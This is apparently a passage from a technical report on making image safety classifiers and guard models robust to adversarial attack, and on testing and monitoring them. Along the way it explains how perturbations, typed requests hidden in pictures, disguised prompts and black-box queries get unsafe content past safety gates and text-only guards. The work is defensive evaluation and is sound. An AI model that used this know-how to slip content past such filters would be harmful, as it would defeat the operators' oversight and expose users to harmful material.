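Newer methods have improved on both. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares TeCoA, FARE and a new method, TRAG, on 16 datasets, using a smaller CLIP model and an attack budget of 2/255. TeCoA scored 49.2% without an attack and 26.3% with one, FARE 57.1% and 29.3%, and TRAG 59.6% and 35.1%. FARE penalises movement of the image embedding equally in every direction, while TRAG penalises it most in the directions in which a caption's embedding moves when its words change slightly.

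TRAG's emphasis suits classifiers built from captions but may suit a safety head less well, because the head's weights are learned from labelled pictures and can point in a direction that captions rarely describe. FARE treats all directions equally, so it protects every linear head to the same extent. None of these experiments compared the two methods on safety heads.

Training with FARE takes about 0.2% of the computing used to train CLIP, according to Schlarmann and colleagues, and the finished backbone takes no more computing to run. The head may not need adversarial training. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* proves, for a simplified network, that attacks during pre-training push each hidden unit to respond to one or a few features, and that an ordinarily trained head can then inherit the robustness. This saves each operator a lot of work, since adversarial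 training can be much slower. In an example from the paper, it took 20 hours instead of one for a small network.

False positives may rise, as they did when Croce and colleagues switched their nearest-neighbour detector from ordinary to robust CLIP.

### A backbone trained on attacks at a larger scale

FARE training is short, which limits both the damage to CLIP and the robustness gained. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) instead started from backbones that other researchers had trained on attacked pictures from billion-scale web collections. They connected these backbones to LLaVA's language model and trained both the connection and the language model to use the new features. The table compares their largest version with the original CLIP and with FARE trained at 4/255. The caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

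| Backbone | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions about text in pictures, no attack | Same questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4% | 9.7% |
| Robust-LLaVA | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3% | 14.5% |

Robust-LLaVA kept about 69% of its caption score under the attack at 4/255, compared with 30% for FARE. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of larger-scale training, because Robust-LLaVA's backbone also has about three times as many parameters and its language model could adapt. The larger backbone takes more compute to run on each picture.

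Accuracy on questions about text in clean images also fell, from 44.1% with the original CLIP to 24.3% with Robust-LLaVA. If that loss carries over to moderation, Robust-LLaVA's backbone would be a poor choice for detecting hateful memes or requests written in images.

Models trained to resist attacks also coped worse with some ordinary image damage. Malik and colleagues measured how much caption scores fell between the mildest and most severe version of each change. In fog, the score fell by 14% with the original CLIP, 57% with Robust-LLaVA and 84% with FARE. Under defocus blur, the losses were 27%, 46% and 61%, in the same order. JPEG compression was an exception, as the original CLIP lost the most (11%, against 2% and 8%). An operator who adopts one of these defences could therefore make a classifier less reliable on images that differ from its training data. The tests contain no safe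 or unsafe labels, so they can't be used to measure the effect on false positives.

### Cleaning up the features of a frozen backbone

Operators who can't retrain the backbone can try to remove the effect of an attack before scoring. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, did this for a detector that uses a frozen DINOv2 backbone to find damaged industrial products. The detector stores the features of small patches from a few pictures of undamaged products. To score a new picture, it measures how far each patch is from its nearest stored patch and averages the largest 1% of those distances.

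The defence uses the original picture and seven copies, each shifted randomly by up to seven pixels. DINOv2 divides pictures into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a shift misaligns the perturbation with the patches. A small network called a feature purifier then corrects each patch's features, and the detector takes the median distance across the eight versions.

The purifier h starts by returning every feature unchanged. Its training loss is the average of

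‖h(p′) − p‖² + ‖h(p) − p‖²

where p is a feature from an unaltered picture and p′ is the same feature after an attack or random noise. The first term rewards the purifier for restoring the original feature, and the second penalises it for changing features that needed no repair. It needs only the few stored pictures and attacked copies of them.

The table shows AUROC for distinguishing damaged products from undamaged ones, with four stored pictures per product and a budget of 8/255. The attacker tried to raise the scores of undamaged products and lower those of damaged ones.

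| Test set | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, defence | Adaptive attack, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

Without the defence, the attack made most damaged products look more normal than undamaged ones. The defence recovered much of the lost performance on MVTec-AD but left AUROC close to chance on MPDD.

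In the adaptive attack, the attacker included the purifier in the search and averaged the gradient over ten random shifts. Khan and Krawczyk report a further loss of 5 to 10 AUROC points on most measures. At the image level, the loss was 9.1 points on MVTec-AD, 4.0 on MPDD and none on VisA, where the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the ordinary one. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so a better search might find a larger loss.

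The random shifts require eight backbone passes per picture, and they may be unnecessary for a gate. The purifier alone had an AUROC of 0.784 on MVTec-AD under the ordinary attack, better than the full defence. The shifts mainly helped locate the damage within a picture, which a gate doesn't need to do. But Khan and Krawczyk don't report results for the purifier alone under the adaptive attack, so the shifts might still help against it.

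The full defence changed AUROC by less than 0.03 on unaltered pictures. The paper gives no false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, so an operator would have to measure it. A purifier in front of a safety head would act as a few extra layers of the head, and those layers can't separate pictures whose embeddings have become nearly the same.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing guarantees protection against every attack up to a certain size, whereas tests can only show that particular attacks failed. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the majority result. A small change to the picture barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

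Suppose the noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the majority verdict with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change δ can alter the smoothed verdict if

‖δ‖₂ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change across all colour values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the guarantee covers changes shorter than 0.58.

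A length of 0.58 is small compared with 12.2, the length of a change of 8/255 in every colour value. It allows every value to change by only about 0.4/255, or a few values to change by much more. A certificate of this kind can therefore be valid without covering the attacks described in the previous section.

The system has to estimate p by sampling noisy copies of the image, and each copy needs its own backbone pass. If all of 1,000 copies receive the same verdict, the system can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a length of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the length rises only to 0.95. Adding noise to the embedding instead would take much less computation, but it would certify the verdict only against small movements of the embedding, and an attacker can cause large ones with small pixel changes.

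A certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's verdict won't change when a picture is altered within a stated limit. The verdict can still be wrong, and if the classifier passes an unsafe picture, it will also pass versions altered within that limit. The guarantee doesn't cover added writing, cropping, a new drawing style or any other change larger than that limit.

Smoothing can also increase false positives, because the noise gives safe pictures embeddings unlike those in the head's training data. Training the head on noisy pictures can reduce this, though the noise still hides fine detail. More noise allows a larger guarantee but usually lowers accuracy.

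Other certificates use a network that can't stretch distances between inputs. LipSim, a measure of image similarity, uses such a network, but Croce and colleagues found that it lost a lot of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar pictures

A gate can abstain when the score is close to the threshold, or when the embedding is far from every training embedding. The first rule catches uncertain verdicts. The second can catch images from new styles or sources, for which the head may give a confident but unreliable score. Both rules add little computation, although searching a large set of stored embeddings takes some time and memory.

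Abstention helps only against attacks that produce unusual embeddings. The universal perturbations of Zhou and colleagues produced them, but the attack on the LAION detector moved unsafe pictures towards safe embeddings, where a test for unfamiliarity is less likely to flag them. An attacker who knows the abstention rule can also search for an embedding that is both familiar and safe.

Unfamiliar pictures are often harmless. A system that abstains on 2% of a million uploads sets aside 20,000 pictures. Blocking them all adds nearly 20,000 false positives, while passing them all removes any benefit from abstaining.

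### Adding a second guard

A second guard with a different backbone may catch pictures that exploit a weakness of the first.

A second classifier with a more robust encoder can stop attacks designed for the first and still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it. Some evidence comes from Schlarmann and colleagues, who computed attacks on one vision-language model, OpenFlamingo, and tried them on another, LLaVA. When both models used the original CLIP encoder, the attacks reduced LLaVA's caption score from about 115 to 25.5. With a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same attacked images. But when the attacks targeted LLaVA with the FARE encoder directly, at the same budget of 4/255, the score fell to 31.0.

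When two separate guards can each block a picture, an attacker has to hide it from both. Combining two backbones in one model doesn't necessarily give the same protection. Malik and colleagues gave one LLaVA model both Robust-LLaVA's backbone and the original CLIP, and its caption score under attack at 4/255 was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust backbone alone. The language model used both sets of features, so disturbing the weaker set was enough to spoil the caption.

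Adding a second guard model requires more computing and produces more false positives. At the speed reported in *SafeVision*, a guard model would need about 87 hours to check a million pictures one at a time. An operator could avoid most of this computing by running the second guard only when the head is uncertain, but an attacker who got the head to score an unsafe picture as confidently safe would then bypass the second guard. Blocking a picture only when both guards flag it would reduce false positives, but an unsafe picture would then pass if either guard missed it.

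### Sending pictures to people

Disagreements and abstentions can go to human reviewers, who look at the picture rather than its embedding. They can usually still see the harmful content easily after an adversarial perturbation. They can also consider context, such as whether the picture comes from a news report.

Human review can remove many false positives before they affect users, but it takes a lot of time. The hypothetical classifier from the first section flags 50,850 of a million uploads, which would take about 424 hours to review at 30 seconds each. Reviewers also see distressing material in the unsafe pictures.

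The labellers of UnsafeBench reached only moderate agreement, so a second human reviewer may overturn some of the first reviewer's decisions even when neither has missed anything.

Reviewing flagged pictures doesn't catch the unsafe ones that the gate has passed. An operator can look for those by checking a random sample of passed uploads, but this catches few of them. If 100 unsafe pictures get through and reviewers check one in every thousand passed pictures, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 100.

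## Which tests would show that the head is a reliable gate?

Before a test can show that the head is reliable, the developer has to state what the head is supposed to do. "The filter is 99% accurate" doesn't specify which harms the filter covers, how many safe pictures it blocks or whether anyone tried to get past it. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends that developers turn each usage rule into a statement of what the safeguards must prevent, and state which attackers and assumptions they have in mind. AISI wrote this for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but a small image filter needs the same kind of statement.

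Suppose a photo-sharing site wants to keep out pornography, gore and self-harm. It might claim the following for its gate:

- On ordinary uploads, the gate misses at most 1% of the unsafe pictures in each category and flags at most 1% of the safe ones.
- Under attack, it misses at most 10% of unsafe pictures. The attacker knows the backbone, can change each colour value by up to 8/255, and can make 1,000 attempts with each picture.

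These limits are invented, and a real operator would have to choose its own. The limit on false positives is essential because without it a gate could catch every unsafe image by blocking everything. The allowance of 1,000 attempts is not generous. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its guide to adversarial machine learning that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The 10% limit is not strict either. If each attacked picture independently has a 10% chance of passing, an attacker with ten pictures has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

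### A programme for testing the claim

| Test | Pass condition for the example site | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Use test pictures with no copies in the training set | At most 1% of unsafe pictures missed in each category | The head recognises harm, when it has memorised photographs |
| Withhold whole sources from training | The same limit on every withheld source | The head recognises harm, when it has learned the look of a collection |
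| Withhold whole harm categories and attack families | The same limit, if the claim covers harms or attacks that nobody has labelled | A head trained on some harms detects all of them |
| Fix the threshold before the test | At most 1% of safe pictures flagged | The best threshold in hindsight would have been available in use |
| Attack through the backbone alone | At most 10% of unsafe pictures missed | A private head makes a public backbone safe |
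| Attack through the full classifier | The same limit if the head is public; otherwise, a recorded miss rate in case it leaks | The gate is robust, when the attacker only lacked information |
| Design an adaptive attack for every defence | The attack limit still holds | A defence works, when older attacks simply ignored it |
| Have people check the altered pictures | Reviewers still see the harm in every picture counted as a bypass | The gate failed, when the attack had destroyed the harmful content |
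| Run the whole system with and without the gate | Fewer harmful outcomes with the gate, at an acceptable cost to safe users | The gate prevented harm that another part of the system would have stopped |

### Keeping the test pictures new

In their study of linear probes, Zhang and colleagues assigned pictures to the training or test set by file hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so identical files always landed in the same set. But resizing or recompressing a file changes its hash completely, so a site whose users repost pictures also has to search for near-copies. It can compare embeddings and ask a person to check the closest pairs.

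It is harder to be sure that the test pictures weren't in the backbone's training data. CLIP's training pictures came from the web, and an operator can't check most of them. Pictures made after the backbone's release are the safest choice.

Testing on new pictures from a familiar source can still overstate the head's accuracy, because colour and lighting alone are enough to predict the labels of some benchmarks. The site should therefore train the head on all its sources except one, test it on the source left out, and repeat this for each source. The worst result is more informative than the average, because if the head does well on photographs and badly on drawings, the average doesn't describe its performance on either.

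Withholding a harm category from training tests whether the head can detect kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. If the site removes all the gore from training and the head then misses most of it, the head can still be a good filter for pornography, but the site can't describe its score as a general measure of how unsafe a picture is. A gate that protects a chat model needs a similar test that withholds attack families. For example, the site could train the head on pictures of typed requests and test it on both harmful and harmless flowcharts.

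### Fixing the threshold

Setting the threshold requires safe pictures that were not used for training or testing. When Zhang and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on image-disjoint splits, they had between 264 and 343 safe examples for each setting. The false-positive rates on the test pictures ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%. A 1% target is more demanding, because with 300 safe pictures the threshold depends on the three that score highest.

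If the site changes the head, the threshold or the way it processes pictures after the test begins, it has to start again with new pictures. Otherwise it is choosing the luckiest result. For example, if a developer builds 20 heads that each miss 1% of unsafe pictures, and tests each on a different set of 300 unsafe pictures, there is a 63% chance that at least one head misses none.

### What no misses in 3,000 pictures would prove

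If the gate's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent unsafe pictures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 3,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. A site that sees no misses in 3,000 pictures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. For any test without misses, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures, so 300 pictures would support a limit of 1%, and 100 pictures a limit of 3%. If the test has one miss, the site needs about 470 pictures to support the 1% limit.

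The site's claim applies to each of three categories separately. If the 3,000 pictures contain 1,000 from each, the bound for each category is 0.3%, which is still well within the claim. If they contain 2,900 pornographic pictures and 50 from each of the other two categories, the bound for gore is about 6%, so the clean result is weak evidence about gore.

The pictures also have to be independent. If all 3,000 are frames from 30 videos, and the frames of one video are so similar that the gate catches all or none of them, the effective sample size is 30. The upper bound is then about 9.5%.

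Most importantly, the bound applies only to pictures drawn from the same distribution as the test set, and an attacker doesn't choose pictures that way. Someone who submits 1,000 random, unaltered unsafe pictures to a gate with a 0.1% miss rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who searches for weaknesses can do far better, as the white-box attack on the LAION detector showed.

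### How many flagged pictures are unsafe?

Suppose the site receives a million pictures, of which 0.1% are unsafe, and the gate has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Safe pictures | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged pictures, or about 9%, are unsafe. If the gate blocks pictures automatically, it will block about ten harmless pictures for every unsafe one. For half the flagged pictures to be unsafe at the same recall, the site would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%.

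A benchmark with many unsafe items hides this problem. About 78% of the items in Wang and colleagues' Omni-UBench are unsafe. If a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate were run on that mix, about 99.7% of the pictures it flagged would be unsafe. The site therefore has to measure the two rates separately and apply them to its own mix of uploads. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 safe pictures.

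### Attacking the backbone, the head and the defences

The backbone-only attack shows how much protection a private head gives, and the white-box attack shows how much would remain if somebody extracted the head. The white-box attack also helps show whether a backbone-only attack failed only because it was poorly targeted. Without the white-box attack, the LAION detector would have looked partly robust.

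Standard attack software needs some changes before it can test a gate. When Mamede and colleagues used the AutoAttack collection on their deepfake detectors, they had to leave out one of its searches because the usual version requires at least three classes. They also shifted the scores so that each attack aimed at the detector's actual threshold. Without that change, an attack set for a threshold of 0.5 might stop at 0.38 and report success, even though a gate that blocks everything above 0.3 would still block the picture. The site would then record the picture as robust, when a slightly longer search might have found a bypass.

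Averaging over attacks can also understate how many pictures are vulnerable. Suppose three attacks are each tried on the same ten pictures, and each gets a different three past the gate. The average success rate is 30%, but nine of the ten pictures are vulnerable. The site should count a picture as missed if any permitted attack gets it through. Counting this way sharply raised the success rates against the deepfake detectors.

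The result also depends on which pictures the test starts with. Mamede and colleagues left out pictures that the detector had already missed, but the site's claim covers all unsafe pictures. If the gate misses 100 of 1,000 unsafe pictures without an attack and half of the other 900 under attack, the attack's success rate is 50%, but the gate's miss rate is 55%.

Every defence then needs to be tested against an attack designed for it. NIST describes how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences by adapting the attack to each. If the gate resizes pictures, for example, the attacker's search has to include the resizing, as it included the purifier in the feature-purification experiment.

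The programme should also include edits that need no optimisation, because a gate that withstands PGD but fails on a cropped photograph would be of little use to the site. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector that judged images of web pages and sent uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring parts of the image.

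### Signs of a broken attack test

High robust accuracy can mean that the gate is strong or that the attack is weak. The following invented results for an image-only gate point to a weak attack.

| Attack on unsafe pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| White-box, 8/255, 10 steps | 62% |
| White-box, 8/255, 100 steps | 48% |
| White-box, 8/255, 1,000 steps | 41% |
| Black-box, 8/255, 1,000 queries | 35% |
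| White-box, unlimited changes | 20% |

With unlimited changes, the attacker can replace every unsafe picture with a safe one that the gate is known to pass. The correct result is therefore 0%, and the remaining 20% shows only that the search missed images that would pass. This check must change for a guard that also takes text as input, such as Llama Guard 3 Vision, because replacing the picture leaves the text unchanged.

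Accuracy also keeps falling as the number of steps grows, so the search hadn't finished after 100 steps and may not have finished after 1,000. The 41% is at best an upper limit on robust accuracy. A more trustworthy test continues until more steps and new random starting points barely change the accuracy.

A black-box attack that outperforms a white-box attack is a warning sign, because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack. The extra information used in the white-box search is probably misleading. One common reason is that the gradient is zero or nearly zero even though larger changes to the image would lower the score. Researchers call this gradient masking.

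Gradient masking can happen in an ordinary safety head. The sigmoid's slope is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which is about 0.000000002 at a score of 20. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(20) to exactly 1, so the calculated slope is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the image appears perfectly robust. Attacking the raw score s instead of the sigmoid output removes the problem.

Some defences have the same effect. If a gate rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels, a tiny change usually makes no difference to the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. NIST describes a technique that overcomes such defences. The attacker runs the defence as it is but replaces its gradient with an approximation when deciding how to change the picture. In the rounding example, the attacker could calculate the gradient as if rounding left each value unchanged.

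A test that shows none of these signs can still be too weak. A limited search that always stops in the same place will look finished, and a weak black-box attack won't reveal that the white-box attack was also weak. It is therefore worth having a second team attack the gate with different methods to test the site's most important claims.

### Does the altered picture still show the harm?

Human reviewers have to check at least a sample of the altered pictures that pass. They should judge each one against the site's policy without knowing whether it has been altered or what the gate decided. Mixing in unaltered safe and unsafe pictures shows how reliable the reviewers are. If two reviewers disagree, a third can decide, and the site can report how often they disagreed.

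An attack that destroys a picture's harmful content hasn't bypassed the gate. The picture should still count in the total as a failed attack. Leaving it out would make the gate look worse than the evidence supports, because the miss rate would cover only pictures that were still harmful after the attack.

With a budget of 8/255, the check will usually confirm what everyone expects, but it matters more with larger changes, heavy cropping or a new drawing style, and perhaps with a robust backbone. Croce and colleagues started with a plain grey picture and changed it until its embedding resembled that of a chosen photograph. The result was meaningless noise with ordinary CLIP but showed recognisable content with robust CLIP. This suggests that a large change that moves a robust backbone's embedding may often change what a person sees too, though the experiment didn't involve unsafe pictures.

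When the gate screens images for a chat model, reviewers also have to read the model's answers, because a jailbreak image causes harm through those answers.

### Testing the head and testing the system

When a chat model sits behind a guard model, either one can refuse a request. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (August 2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the linear-probe study, measured how many of the refusals came from the guard model. The study covers guard models, most of which read only text, rather than image safety heads.

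The team placed WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two vision-language models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. In each setting they sent 100 harmful requests, either written in a picture or sent as text disguised as code or formal logic. When the guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and never passes the request to the model, so the team could count blocks by looking for that exact message and use another model to recognise refusals among the remaining answers.

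| What WildGuard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in the picture | 0 | all of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in use, because a guard that could read the plain request would already have defeated the disguise. But an evaluator can create it by accident if the test software stores the original request next to the attacker's version and passes the wrong one to the defence. Zhang and colleagues found both versions stored together in a widely used benchmark, but they don't claim that this inflated any particular published result.

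Blocking a high share of requests doesn't show that the guard prevented much harm, because the model might have refused them anyway. Measuring the harm prevented requires a comparison with the unguarded model. Without WildGuard, 39% to 60% of the disguised requests got harmful answers. When WildGuard received what the attacker sent, 25% to 48% did, a reduction of 9 to 20 percentage points depending on the model and disguise. When it received the plain request, the reduction appeared to be 38 to 59 points.

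The team also sent 100 plainly written harmful requests, once as typed text and once as text in a picture. WildGuard blocked all the typed requests and none of those in pictures. A text-only version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 typed requests and none in pictures. Both models also allowed all 200 harmless requests in pictures, so they gave the same output whatever the picture contained. GuardReasoner-VL, which also takes pictures as input, blocked 99 requests in each form.

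The text-only guard's complete failure barely showed when it was paired with a cautious model. When the requests were in pictures, InternVL3-8B and its guard together stopped 100 of 100 with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 of 100 with a text-only guard. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of its 100, but the text-only guard blocked none, so the model itself refused all 91. Pixtral-12B answered many such requests. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 60% without a guard to 2% with GuardReasoner-VL, but stayed at 59% and 61% with the text-only guards.

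An image-only head has the opposite limitation, because it never receives the typed request. If the model behind it refuses most harmful text, the whole system may score very well even though the head contributed nothing. An operator who later connects the same head to a model that refuses less would lose that protection.

The operator can separate the head's effect from the model's own refusals by running a closed test that records the head's verdicts but sends every request to the model. Suppose the head flags 600 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 500 of those 600 and 250 of the 400 that the head passes. In normal use, the system would stop 850 requests, and the head would appear responsible for 600 of them. The model alone would refuse 750, so the head prevents only 100 harmful answers. Running harmless requests through the same test shows how many useful answers the head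 would block.

The combination also needs a separate test because adding a check can force the operator to change the thresholds. In the linear-probe study, Zhang and colleagues combined a probe on SmolVLM2 with a second check in which the model received a written safety policy. On VSCBench, the probe alone had a recall of 34.9% and a false-positive rate of 2.4%. When either check could flag an item, recall fell to 20.6% and the false-positive rate rose to 3.6%. Recall fell because the researchers had chosen new thresholds to keep false positives within 5% on the calibration data. With fixed thresholds, adding a second check could not have lowered recall.

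An upload site may have no chat model, but the head is still part of a larger system. The test should send full-size files through the real upload page, including resizing, compression and human review, and record which step stopped each unsafe picture. Otherwise, the head might get credit for pictures that the reviewers caught.

### Who decides whether the evidence is enough?

AISI recommends involving outside parties, either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. Its five steps end with a decision on whether the evidence and the plan for regular reassessment are sufficient. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later paper by AISI, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, connects that decision to a risk estimate. Testers measure how much effort an attacker needs, then use a model to estimate how much misuse that effort would deter.

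For the photo-sharing site, a useful result might be that skilled testers need two hours to get one unsafe picture through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would make the effort and how much harm each picture would do. AISI also proposes testing safeguards separately and combining the results, because testing them all together is often impractical. An operator who does this has to check whether the safeguards fail on the same pictures, which is more likely if they share a backbone.

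NIST published two drafts in 2026 that can help an operator organise the testing, though the operator still has to decide how many misses are tolerable. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January, covers choosing objectives, running tests and reporting results for language models and AI agents. In it, NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, from August, is broader and includes ordinary machine-learning classifiers. It offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Public comments on it closed on 6 October.

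### Monitoring after release

Test results describe the gate only as it was on the day of testing. Uploads change, attackers learn, and an engineer may replace the image-resizing software without realising that this changes the embeddings. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for NIST through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They focus on generative AI but consider the ideas relevant to other machine learning. Their six kinds of monitoring include checking whether a system still works as intended and whether it is secure against attacks. They found that validated methods are only beginning to emerge, and that experts hadn't agreed on how often to monitor or how much to automate.

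Random checks of passed uploads can miss even a complete failure of the gate. In the example with a million uploads, 0.1% are unsafe. If the gate passed everything, a random sample of 3,000 uploads would contain three unsafe pictures on average, with a 5% chance of containing none.

The site can measure recall more efficiently by regularly submitting known unsafe pictures through a closed test account. The pictures should be new, and the developers should keep them out of training. If the site submits 500 each month and the true miss rate is 1%, it should expect about five misses. More than ten would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so they would be a good reason to investigate. This test can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to include, so the site still needs user reports and random checks.

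Changes in the scores can give an earlier warning. If the share of flagged uploads suddenly halves, reviewers can find out whether the cause is a new kind of picture, a software fault or a real fall in unsafe uploads. Many nearly identical uploads from one account may indicate a black-box attack in progress, though an attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts. Reviewers should also check the pictures closest to the threshold, because the phishing study found evasion attempts among the uncertain cases. They should include some low-scoring pictures too, since a successful attack may push the score far below the threshold.

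AISI's safety case uses a continuous estimate of risk after release, based for example on repeated testing or rewards for people who report a way around the safeguards. The operator has to be able to act on that estimate. The photo-sharing site could decide before launch that, if there are more than ten misses in the monthly test, it will send all uploads with moderately high scores to human review until it has found and fixed the cause. The site should also repeat the full test programme whenever it changes the backbone, the head, the threshold or the processing of uploaded files.
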